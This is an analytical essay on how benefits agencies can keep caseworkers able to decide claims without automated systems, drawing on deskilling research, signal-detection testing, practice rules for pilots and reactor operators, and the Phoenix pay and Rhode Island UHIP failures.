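The history that Ho and colleagues recount partly supports this reply. After nearly a decade of litigation over MiDAS, more than 8,000 people in Michigan received a $20 million settlement, at most about $2,500 each on average. The contractors behind the $47 million system paid only $180,000 in a federal settlement. An agency is unlikely to pay for spare caseworkers because of liability that comes so late and costs a vendor so little.

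Duties to measure performance seem to have worked better. A federal judge ordered Missouri's food assistance agency to report its average call waiting times and the share of applications it denied because applicants had not completed an interview in time. A 1998 law made the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, consider fair treatment of taxpayers when evaluating employees, and the agency went on to measure waiting times and the accuracy of its advice. Funding also matters. Some observers partly blame Congress's failure to fund the work for slow progress under the Evidence Act, a later federal law on evaluation.

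Ho and colleagues would require agencies to compare an AI system with the human service it would replace. They do not assume the human service is good. In 2023, nearly half of SNAP denials were improper or came without adequate notice. The comparison could also give continuity planners current figures for how long staff take to decide a claim by hand and how often they get it wrong.

Green's criticism is strongest when a system keeps running but produces wrong results, because reviewers may defer to it. It is weaker in an outage, when reviewers have no result to defer to. A caseworker who would have approved a bad recommendation may still decide a claim correctly from the papers. An oversight duty can therefore fail at its stated purpose and still lead an agency to employ people who are useful when the software stops. But those people must know the casework, and a duty to have "competent"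 overseers does not guarantee that they will.

A law could directly require an agency to be able to do a set amount of work by hand. For the invented agency, it might require staff to show once a year that they can decide 500 urgent claims a day without the software, and that the agency could keep this up for a month. The agency would then have to keep 54 people practiced in deciding claims by hand, and its managers could budget for the cost. This has precedents outside casework, since American reactor operators and airline pilots must already meet minimum requirements for recent practice.

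## Evidence on how unaided skill declines once a task is automated

Requiring staff to practise a task by hand is worth paying for only if people lose the ability to do it after software takes it over. Researchers have found signs of this loss among accountants, doctors, pilots, programmers and school students, though some studies found none. None of these researchers tested benefit assessors, tax officials or other caseworkers before and after automation, so an agency has to judge how far the results apply to its own staff.

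### An accounting firm that gave up its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the example closest to casework, a Finnish company of almost 1,000 people whose services include accounting for other firms. The company, called AccComp in the paper, used specialised software to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose cost a firm writes off over several years. Finnish firms may write off one amount in their accounts and another in their tax return, and their accountants must track the difference. The software calculated both amounts and produced a completed tax form.

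In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced the software with a general accounting system, which left the accountants to do most of this work in Excel. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the two sets of write-offs, which the old software had done automatically. Before the change, the accountants had told managers which features they wanted, but not this one, because they did not know it existed. One accountant said the managers had dropped it as a "luxury feature" without realising what it did.

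A benefits caseworker could make the same kind of mistake. A caseworker who does not know that childcare costs affect an award will not look up the rule, even though they could look up a rate they had forgotten.

The accountants taught themselves the work again. They read the regulations and the old software's manual, copied the software's tax form into Excel and worked backwards from the form to the calculations. They compared their results with old client accounts, solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals. AccComp ran workshops, made outside training compulsory and hired the old software's supplier to trace the errors. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One of them, who had handled fixed assets as a sideline, was by then spending most of her time on them.

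An agency in the middle of an outage would have fewer resources and less time than AccComp's staff, who could still open the old software to look at past accounts, could get help from its supplier, and had months to correct the figures.

The evidence is limited. The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, only three of whom had worked with both systems. A follow-up raised the total to 25 interviews, but only four employees had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody tested the accountants' skills, so the size of the loss is unknown. The accountants were recalling events from years earlier, and they resented losing the software, which may have biased what they said. The two papers also give different figures for how long AccComp had used the software (more than a decade and seven years).

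### How the loss stayed hidden

The follow-up study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), explains why nobody noticed the problem while the software was running. Fixed-asset accounting is tedious, so the accountants were glad to leave it to a program that made almost no mistakes. They gradually stopped checking its reports, following its calculations and keeping up with tax law. As their skill faded, manual work became harder, so they depended on the software even more.

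Their managers also saw little reason to enforce training, because the software saved time and caused no visible trouble. AccComp had appointed one "key user" to attend outside courses and teach the other accountants. It encouraged the others to attend too but did not require it, and it never assessed what they knew. One accountant recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software would handle any rule change. The key user left soon after AccComp dropped the software, taking most of the remaining expertise.

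The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that function. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think it may have increased the accountants' reliance on the software, because they knew an explanation was there if they needed one. An agency should therefore be cautious about counting an explanation screen as a safeguard unless it knows that staff use it.

Because skill is hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers look for signs that it is fading. Staff may no longer know what the software does with a case, keep up with rule changes, or check its results. These are sensible things to ask about, and practising accountants who reviewed the model found it useful. But the signs come from the same few interviews, and the researchers did not test whether these signs predict how well someone works unaided.

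Earlier studies of auditors mostly found the same. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which long-term use of computerised decision aids reduced auditors' knowledge of their field and of how to do the work. Another study they cite found no deskilling from the large systems that companies use to manage their operations. They suggest that the results may differ because some programs only advise on a decision while others carry out the whole process. If so, a benefits office whose software only suggests an award may lose less skill than one whose software also gathers the evidence, calculates the amount and writes the letter.

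### What happened in the colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would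 have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study cannot show that lost skill caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of centres that never received AI. Other changes that winter could also have lowered the detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do much of their searching.

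The later group of patients was also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but included more men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers it likely that such differences still affect the result.

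Chance may also explain part of the decline, because detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period will probably have a lower rate in the next, whether or not it buys new software.

Doctors also found adenomas less often in examinations done with AI (25.3 percent) than in those done before AI arrived (28.4 percent), although that difference could be due to chance. One would expect a drop both with and without AI if something about the winter had lowered detection generally.

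Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did 47 percent of the later examinations without it, and three months of partial help seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. If so, a rule requiring regular unaided practice would do little for people who already do nearly half their work unaided.

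Other evidence from colonoscopy is more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. It found no decline in their performance without AI. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved, even when the AI was off, while the others did not change. But the study covered only one centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system. A review of bowel cancer technology, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, describes the evidence as inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

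The 21 percent relative fall in the Polish result was in how often doctors found something, not how fast they worked, and nobody has established what caused it. A continuity planner should therefore not subtract it from an office's manual output.

### Pilots and skills that fade without use

Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study of airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation. Casner and colleagues found that these pilots kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as working out where the aircraft is and what to do next.

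Casework is almost entirely that kind of thinking. A caseworker has to decide which rule applies, notice when a document is missing and judge whether the final amount is plausible.

The same pattern appears outside aviation. According to Gan and Gan, Arthur and colleagues reported in 1998 that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Deciding a claim is a cognitive task that demands accuracy. Later work on safety-critical jobs found that retention also depends on the original training, practice or refresher courses, and the complexity of the task.

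Recent practice may matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. If the same is true of casework, a list of employees who once decided claims by hand is a poor guide to how well an office could work by hand now, unless the list also records when they last did so.

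But that test was mostly about controlling the aircraft, the part of flying least like casework. Pilots who practise more may also differ in other ways from those who practise less. Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of the evidence from aviation or medicine isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided performance. That evidence also includes no figure for how much skill a caseworker loses in a year.

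### People who never learn the task

An employee hired after a task is automated starts without the skill to do it by hand. At AccComp, two accountants joined at about the time the software arrived. They could handle ordinary write-offs but never learned the difficult ones, even though they were legally responsible for many clients' records.

Experiments with learners suggest how this decline happens. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises research by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast among high school students using an AI tutor without safeguards. The students solved more problems with the tutor, but after it was withdrawn they scored lower than classmates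 who had never used it.

A trainee caseworker could give a supervisor the same false impression. With the software running, the trainee processes as many claims as an experienced colleague, and the supervisor can't tell from the output that only the colleague could do the work without it.

Warning trainees about this may not be enough. Singh and colleagues also cite research in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term harm. How people use the AI also seems to matter, since Gan and Gan note that results in Shen and Tamkin's experiment varied with how participants used it. Having staff record a provisional answer first, which may reduce automation bias, might therefore also help trainees learn. But none of these findings covers years of employment, and benefit law is much broader than a programming library or a school exam.

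Experience in a neighbouring field may protect staff less than managers expect. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer works in a new programming language. In a benefits agency, the equivalent would be a skilled housing caseworker who has moved to disability claims and has only handled them with the software.

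Staff turnover can reduce an agency's ability to work by hand even if nobody forgets how. Suppose 15 percent of the invented agency's 120 caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements only confirm the software's results. After six years, only about 45 of the 120 will have ever decided a claim by hand, fewer than the 54 the agency needs to keep up with urgent claims alone.

### How far the evidence applies to public officials

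Related research on government does not show how officials' unaided skill declines after automation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study of electronic government which found that greater use of computers raised the technical and social skills officials needed. That study covered the skills the jobs required and did not test what officials could still do without the computers.

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that an organisation does not automatically regain its staff's judgement when it withdraws an AI system. One of the paper's two cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud after using an algorithm to flag applications. The consequences Frimpong lists, which include debt, lost public trust and slow compensation, do not show how well officials could assess applications once the algorithm was gone.

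Such measurements are scarce in other professions too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about doctors' skill after exposure to AI. Surveys are easier to find. In one that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, but the survey did not test skill. Some agencies may have better evidence in their own files, such as error rates for claims that staff decided by hand during outages several years apart.

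Without a direct study of casework, we have to judge by how it differs from the other professions. Some of these differences suggest that casework skill is more fragile. A pilot who drifts off course can see it on the instruments within seconds, while a caseworker may learn of a mistake only when an appeal succeeds months later. The accountants at AccComp also waited months for the first complaints. People who get feedback so late can easily overestimate their ability, and they will relearn the work more slowly.

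Casework rules also keep changing, whereas an adenoma looks much the same from one year to the next. A caseworker who remembers the rules of three years ago perfectly may still calculate today's award wrongly. Software makes this worse because someone else updates it. From the first rule change after automation, staff can keep confirming correct results without learning what has changed, so their manual skill can start to go out of date.

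Mistakes in casework are also often hard to see. An award that is £8 a week too low looks like any other, and the claimant may not know the right amount. Claimants are more likely to complain about a refusal, so an agency that judges its staff by complaints and appeals could miss a steady increase in small errors.

Other differences suggest that caseworkers would cope better than endoscopists without automated help. Many claims are simple, and a caseworker, unlike an endoscopist, can stop to look something up. Staff who still handle the difficult cases also stay in practice at the hardest part of the work.

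These advantages probably protect accuracy better than speed. The accountants at AccComp eventually found the rules they needed, but they were still improving about two years after the change.

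## Testing staff without the system and calculating the reserve of skill

Nobody has published a figure for how fast caseworkers lose the ability to work unaided, so an agency that wants one has to test its own staff. Gan and Gan describe a test in which someone adds known mistakes, called seeded errors, to files already confirmed as correct.

In a benefits office, a senior assessor could take some closed claims, ask a colleague to confirm the awards independently, and then alter half of them. One altered award might leave out childcare costs, and another might average the wrong months of a self-employed claimant's earnings. Reviewers would then go through all the files with the automated check switched off. The office would count hits (altered files that reviewers flag) and false alarms (correct files that they flag).

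A test with planted errors measures only how well staff catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. The files should also resemble the ones staff would face in a real failure. If the checker is likely to fail because it can't handle a new type of claim, a test on familiar claims will overstate the staff's skill. Reviewers who know that half the files are wrong will also probably search harder than on an ordinary day. Mixing a few planted errors into normal work would avoid this, but the office would need a reliable way to remove them before any payment went out.

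### Scoring the test

The hit rate alone is misleading, because a reviewer who flags every file catches every error. Gan and Gan therefore use the sensitivity index from signal detection theory, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(10%) is −1.282, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(90%) is 1.282. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates it.

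Suppose each file gives a reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of correct files vary around one average, and impressions of wrong files vary around a higher one. d′ is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who can't tell wrong files from correct ones has a d′ of zero, however many files they flag.

Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors and wrongly flag 10 of 100 clean files. Their d′ is 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81. A second team that flags files more readily catches 90 errors but also flags 40 clean files, so its d′ is only about 1.53.

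Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′ because the squares for independent sources of evidence can be added together. The first team's square is 3.26 (before rounding d′). To catch 90 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate, it would need a d′ of 2.56, whose square is 6.57. People with no training in the task would still notice some errors, and Gan and Gan's illustration gives them a square of 0.25. Subtracting that from both figures leaves the team with 3.01 units of trained skill, less than half of the 6.32 it needs. A real agency should replace the 0.25 with the squared d′ of untrained people tested on the same files.

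The agency can close part of this gap without training by telling reviewers to flag more files. If it accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the team would catch about 83 percent of errors with the same d′, and the skill needed to catch 90 percent would fall from 6.32 to 4.26. However, reviewers who check 500 correct files a day would wrongly flag 50 more of them, and reworking those at 45 minutes each would take more than five people.

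Repeating the test with the checker switched on can reveal automation bias. Suppose the checker alone catches 90 percent of errors at a 10 percent false-alarm rate, which gives a squared sensitivity (d′²) of 6.57. Adding the reviewers' 3.26 gives 9.83, so together they should catch about 97 percent at the same false-alarm rate. If they catch only 91 percent, the reviewers are adding almost nothing. They may be deferring to the checker or missing the same errors. This calculation works only if the checker gives a graded score, because a pass or fail result discards information.

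The agency should also keep testing the checker by itself on new cases. If an update made it ignore childcare costs, its score on files with errors in those costs would fall sharply, even though nobody had reported an outage.

### How far to trust a score

With 100 seeded and 100 clean files, the standard error of the first team's d′ is about 0.22. A 95 percent confidence interval for its trained skill runs from roughly 1.7 to 4.7 units. The interval is wide, but all of it is below 6.32, so the test is large enough to show that the team falls short.

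One caseworker's test is far too small to show how quickly skill is fading. If staff lose 10 percent of their trained skill each quarter, the first quarter's loss is 0.30 units, while the standard error of a single score is about 0.8. For the loss to be twice its standard error, each of the two tests would need about 5,000 seeded files and 5,000 clean ones. After a year, the expected loss is about 1.0 unit, and 400 of each would be enough. An agency should therefore pool results across a team and compare them from year to year, and it should not read much into one caseworker's bad quarter.

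Here, adding 300 clean files cuts the standard error of d′ to 0.16, while adding 300 seeded files cuts it only to 0.18. Clean files help more because false alarms are rare, so a few more or fewer change d′ a lot.

With several years of scores and records of how much each person practised, the agency can estimate how fast its own staff lose skill by comparing each score with the previous one. Random error in the scores would make skill appear to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test in half and using one half to adjust the other.

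### The reserve calculation

A team that exactly meets the requirement on the first day of an outage will soon fall below it if skill keeps fading and new training takes time to work. Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their trained skill each quarter, and training that starts when the outage begins takes four quarters to help. The staff must then meet the requirement at the start and for the next three quarters without new training. After three quarters they will have 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, of their original skill, so they must begin with 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372, times the requirement.

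For the invented team, 1.372 times 6.32 is 8.67, almost three times the 3.01 it has. To still catch 90 percent of errors three quarters after the checker fails, staff would have to catch about 96 percent when it fails. If the team starts from its present score, its hit rate will fall from 70 percent to about 61 percent over the same period.

Staff turnover increases the reserve an agency needs. If 4 percent of the team also leave each quarter and untrained people replace them, the multiplier rises from 1.372 to about 1.55.

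Other circumstances reduce the reserve needed. If training already under way will add 0.63 units a quarter, it replaces the loss and the team can start with 6.32 units. A month-long outage requires no buffer for later quarters, and checking files by hand during a longer one may itself restore skill. The full multiplier is more relevant when an agency has to withdraw a faulty checker and cannot replace it for a year. Even then, the agency may be able to delay decisions or use a second, independent checker instead of keeping so much skill in reserve.

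The calculation measures the accuracy of checking but not its speed. A caseworker who finds every error but needs two hours per file would get a perfect score. The same test session should therefore include some timed claims that staff decide from the papers alone.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Managers who know how much skill they need may still choose to keep less. Gan and Gan model three organisations that differ only in the quality of their automated checker. Each can pay for training and for practice on routine work, and tries to minimise the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. The table shows what happens when an outage follows a long period of normal operation.

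| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | Caught when an outage starts | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the organisation with the best checker, staff are only slightly better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6 percent. They recover fairly quickly because retraining is assumed to start at once and help from the next period, which is generous for benefit law.

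The managers' decision is reasonable, because a good checker leaves few errors for people to find. In the model, one more unit of skill would help staff working with the best checker catch only about 0.2 more of every 100 errors during normal running, compared with about 10 more if the same staff worked with the weakest checker. The extra unit would be very useful in an outage, but outages take up only a fifth of the time in the illustration. Managers cut practice first because it takes people away from faster automated work, whereas a little training takes few resources.

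Over the long run this choice also produces fewer missed errors. The organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, against 15.0 percent with the weakest, although it misses more during outages (41.3 percent against 23.0). An agency that cares only about the total should accept the extra misses during outages. But these figures are calculated as if errors were equally common at all times, and a bad software update could disable the checker and create errors at the same time. An agency that had planned for equal rates would then have kept too little skill.

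Suppose a minimum standard required each organisation to always be able to catch at least half of all errors without its checker. The two organisations with weaker checkers would have no extra costs, because they already keep enough skill. The one with the best checker would have costs about 15 percent higher, or 0.81 per period in the model's units, still well below the 1.20 and 1.84 of the other two. These results give an agency no reason to refuse a better checker, but they suggest spending part of the savings on keeping staff able to work without it.

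An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its errors keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when an outage starts, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it. Benefits agencies may be in this position, because when an award is £8 a week too low, the claimant bears the loss and the agency saves money unless someone appeals. Managers could competently minimise the agency's own costs and still leave claimants badly protected, which is a reason for a legislature or an auditor to set the standard.

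Gan and Gan assume that skill fades by 15 percent a period, that reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of correct work, and that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time. Such a checker is unusually unreliable, and with rarer outages a cost-minimising organisation would have less reason to keep skill. If the same total downtime comes in longer outages, the first unit of skill is worth more once an outage has begun, so an agency can learn little from average uptime about how prepared it should be.

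The central result also depends on the checker being a substitute for people. Some tools make an expert more useful, for example by pointing to evidence that only an expert can interpret, and a better tool of that kind might lead an agency to keep more skill. No one has tested which pattern holds in an office. Gan and Gan propose giving a checker to different teams in random order and testing each team without it over time.

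### A model in which skill matters only when AI fails

Singh and colleagues reach a different conclusion about better AI. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's workers are less productive than its AI, so involving them in the work reduces output today. The firm involves them only to have capable people when the AI fails. It therefore invests less in their skill if it expects future AI to fail less often, but its investment does not change if it expects future AI to do better work and fail just as often.

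In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a better checker reduces investment even if outages stay equally common. This is because reviewers normally add their own evidence to the checker's, so a better checker replaces some of their contribution. Singh and colleagues' workers contribute nothing useful while the AI is running. A benefits office whose staff check each award is closer to Gan and Gan's model, and one whose software issues awards by itself is closer to Singh and colleagues'. A manager in the second kind of office should look mainly at how often the system fails when deciding how much skill to keep.

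Singh and colleagues also show why reliable systems make skill harder to keep. In their model, workers learn partly by taking over when the AI fails, so rarer failures mean less practice. With the rates of learning and forgetting in their illustration, workers must take part in 57 percent of the work to keep their skill if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and in 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. Few agencies would buy software that required staff to take part in so much of the work, so in practice they would need separate exercises, which the model leaves out.

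The firm in this model gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they improve fastest and cost least to train. Once workers can move to a rival that pays the same wage, the firm may favour its most skilled workers instead, since they care most about jobs that build skill. If workers respond only weakly to chances to build skill, the firm invests less in training than it would if they could not leave. The model's assumption of fixed wages fits civil service pay bands reasonably well. But the firm maximises profit, while an agency that must decide 500 urgent claims a day needs a certain number of competent people whether or not training them is profitable.

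### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

Two industries set a practice floor rather than leaving this choice to the employer. The floor is the minimum amount of recent work a person must have done to be allowed to do the job.

US federal regulations (eCFR, *Licenses*, 2026) require an operator at a nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the role. Operators of other reactors, such as research reactors, need only four hours a quarter.

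Those shifts mostly keep operators familiar with a plant that is running normally. The rules cover abnormal conditions separately, through an annual operating test, a written examination and a training programme that repeats at least every two years. Each year operators must practise events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, which they may do on a simulator that closely resembles their plant. They must also keep up with changes to the plant's design and procedures, the equivalent of rule changes in a benefits office.

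These requirements may change. In September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to "add flexibility" to the licensing of control-room staff (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The NRC's slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), list the operators' licence rules among those under revision. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

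An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, according to eCFR's *Pilot qualification* (2026). Those made in an approved simulator count. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can ask for further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient. This return test is harder than the routine requirement, which makes sense when a pilot's skill is in doubt.

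The pilot rule requires a number of landings but does not require the pilot to fly them without automation. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations. Gan and Gan report that three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found the agency poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by counting the claims a caseworker has handled without recording whether the software was on.

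Both sets of rules show that regulators can enforce a combination of regular practice, periodic testing and supervised return, though neither proves that its minimum is right. Outside inspection also matters. Bauer (2026) argues in *Insuring the Fallback* that a firm's claim to have preserved skill is more credible when an insurer audits its training logs, drills and staff rosters.

### A practice floor for a benefits office

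The hypothetical agency needs 54 people to decide its 500 urgent claims a day by hand. It might have 70 people practise regularly, to allow for leave, sickness and departures. Each would decide ten live claims a quarter without the software, which would then process the same claims. Caseworkers would see within minutes where their answers differed from the software's, instead of waiting months for an appeal. Some of the differences would be the software's mistakes.

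If a claim takes 45 minutes by hand and 15 with the software, the 40 practice claims take each person an extra 20 hours a year. An annual test of 12 files at 20 minutes each adds four hours, and briefings on rule changes might add seven. For 70 people that comes to 2,170 hours. Preparing 120 test files at an hour each brings the total to 2,290 hours, about one and a half full-time jobs. If staff time costs £25 an hour, this costs about £57,000 a year, plus a little for supervising people who miss the minimum.

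With 12 files each, the 70 caseworkers would produce 840 results, enough for a reasonable chance of detecting a 10 percent quarterly loss over a year. Seven people would see each file, so one unusually hard file would affect seven results and make the estimate somewhat less precise.

Ten claims a quarter is a guess. The agency should raise the number if scores fall and could lower it if they hold steady for several years. It should also time the practice claims. If staff now need an hour for each claim, the 500 urgent claims require 72 people, and a reserve of 70 is too small even if nobody is ill.

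New employees need a different rule, since they will not learn the job from ten claims a quarter. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require a person to complete a minimum number of unaided cases before getting access to AI. The benefits office could do the same, with a supervisor checking each claim.

Practice costs little as long as the agency employs the people anyway. Suppose better software cuts the time staff spend on a claim to three minutes, so that 15 people can handle the normal intake. If the agency kept 70, the 55 not needed for routine work would cost about £2.1 million a year at the same hourly rate. The agency could recover some of that by giving them appeals, home visits or complicated cases, provided it could call them back when the software failed.

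## When to release the staff a new system is meant to replace

An agency usually decides how many people a new system will replace while it is writing the business case for funding. The system does not exist yet, so the projected savings depend on a forecast of how fast people will work with it. Once those savings are in the budget, managers have to cut the posts on schedule, even if the software is late or does less than its makers promised.

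Before Indiana signed a contract to automate and outsource the handling of welfare applications, the Office of Governor Mitch Daniels' *Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes* (2006) promised nearly $500 million in administrative savings over ten years. The saving was the difference between the forecast cost of the contract and the $2.1 billion that officials thought they would spend modernising the system themselves. In Rhode Island, officials used estimated savings to defend the rising cost of a new benefits system, according to the Rhode Island Office of the Auditor General's *UHIP/RIBridges and HealthSource RI Project Costs* (2017). The projected cost had grown from $118 million in 2012 to $487 million in 2016.

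### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government pays about 290,000 employees. In 2009 it began replacing its 40-year-old pay system with Phoenix, commercial software that IBM would adapt. It also moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year, mainly by employing fewer pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. It replaced about 1,200 advisor positions in the 46 departments with 460 advisors and 90 support staff in Miramichi. Another 55 departments kept their own advisors, who numbered about 800.

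The plan required each advisor to handle pay for far more employees. The average had been 184 employees per advisor. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected 200 after centralisation and at least 400 with Phoenix.

| | Files per advisor | Capacity of 460 advisors | Advisors needed for 184,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before centralisation | 184 | 84,640 | 1,000 |
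| Expected after centralisation | 200 | 92,000 | 920 |
| Actual, July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 | 1,227 |
| Expected with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 | 460 |

The 46 departments had 184,000 employees, so the plan would work only if every advisor handled 400 files from the start.

The department could check the first step of this forecast before Phoenix existed, because the Miramichi centre began work on the old system. By July 2015, six months after hiring finished, the department knew that each advisor could handle only about 150 files. Many experienced advisors had chosen not to move to Miramichi, and the Auditor General of Canada attributed the low output largely to their replacements' lack of training and experience. The centre already had 92,000 files, 23,000 more than it could handle, and was due to receive another 92,000. At 150 files each, handling all 184,000 would take about 1,227 advisors,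 slightly more than the number of positions the government had eliminated. The executives running the project did not hire more advisors or lower their forecast.

The starting figure of 184 files per advisor also needed checking, because dividing 184,000 files by the 1,200 old positions gives only 153 each. Vacant posts might explain the difference. But if 153 was more accurate, the new advisors were nearly as fast as the old ones, and the business case had overestimated how many files either group could handle.

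Work was piling up before Phoenix replaced the old pay system. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports 41,774 outstanding pay requests at the pay centre in January 2015 and 95,589 a year later. Some of the increase came from newly transferred files, but the centre completed more requests than it received in only two months of 2015.

IBM estimated in 2012 that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and implement, but the approved budget was $155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives removed or deferred more than 100 functions, including processing retroactive pay. People would have to do that work by hand, yet the executives did not revise the expected savings.

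The executives had planned to try the Phoenix pay system in one department first. In June 2015 they cancelled the pilot because the software had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. In February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and keeping the old system running alongside Phoenix. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. Their contingency plan, finished less than two weeks before the launch, mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working. It did not cover what to do if Phoenix kept running but paid people wrongly, and nobody tested the plan.

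By January 2016, when 14 departments raised significant concerns about the Phoenix pay system, the government had already released staff it needed to keep the old system running, which made Phoenix harder to delay. Officials told the heads of departments that postponing it also carried risks, including a lack of money and pay advisors for the old system.

Phoenix went live in two waves, in February and April 2016. Outstanding requests reached 206,223 by the end of April and 494,534 by June 2017. By then the government owed 51,000 employees a total of $228 million, and 59,000 employees owed it $295 million. It opened temporary pay offices and hired more advisors, but the queue was still growing when the audit ended.

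The backlog has lasted for years. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* reports that 233,653 transactions were still waiting on 30 September 2025, 155,217 of them more than a year old. The government wants to clear the backlog before it moves to a replacement, Dayforce, so that it doesn't carry old errors into the new system.

### Rhode Island's layoffs

Rhode Island cut far fewer people, but it let some of them go after it had seen the new system fail. In September 2016 the state launched the Unified Health Infrastructure Project (UHIP), software from the consulting firm Deloitte that determines eligibility for food assistance, Medicaid health coverage and other benefits. It sent layoff notices to 70 employees, mostly social workers. A month after the launch, Klamkin reported for WPRO radio that 15 of the 70 would lose their jobs that weekend, while most of the others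 had found work in other state agencies. Thousands of people had already gone without benefit payments. The state later said the layoffs came before the launch. That may be true of the notices, but if Klamkin's timing is right, the state could still have kept the last 15 people.

Almost three months after the launch, with about 13,000 applications waiting, Governor Gina Raimondo admitted that the layoffs had been a mistake and ordered the department to hire 35 temporary workers. "We underestimated how much people power we would need," she said, according to ABC6's *UHIP* (2016).

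The 15 layoffs cannot explain a backlog of that size. At ten applications a day each, those workers would have decided about 5,000 in the roughly seven weeks before the governor acted. But the number laid off probably understates the loss, because caseworkers who move to other agencies also stop processing benefits.

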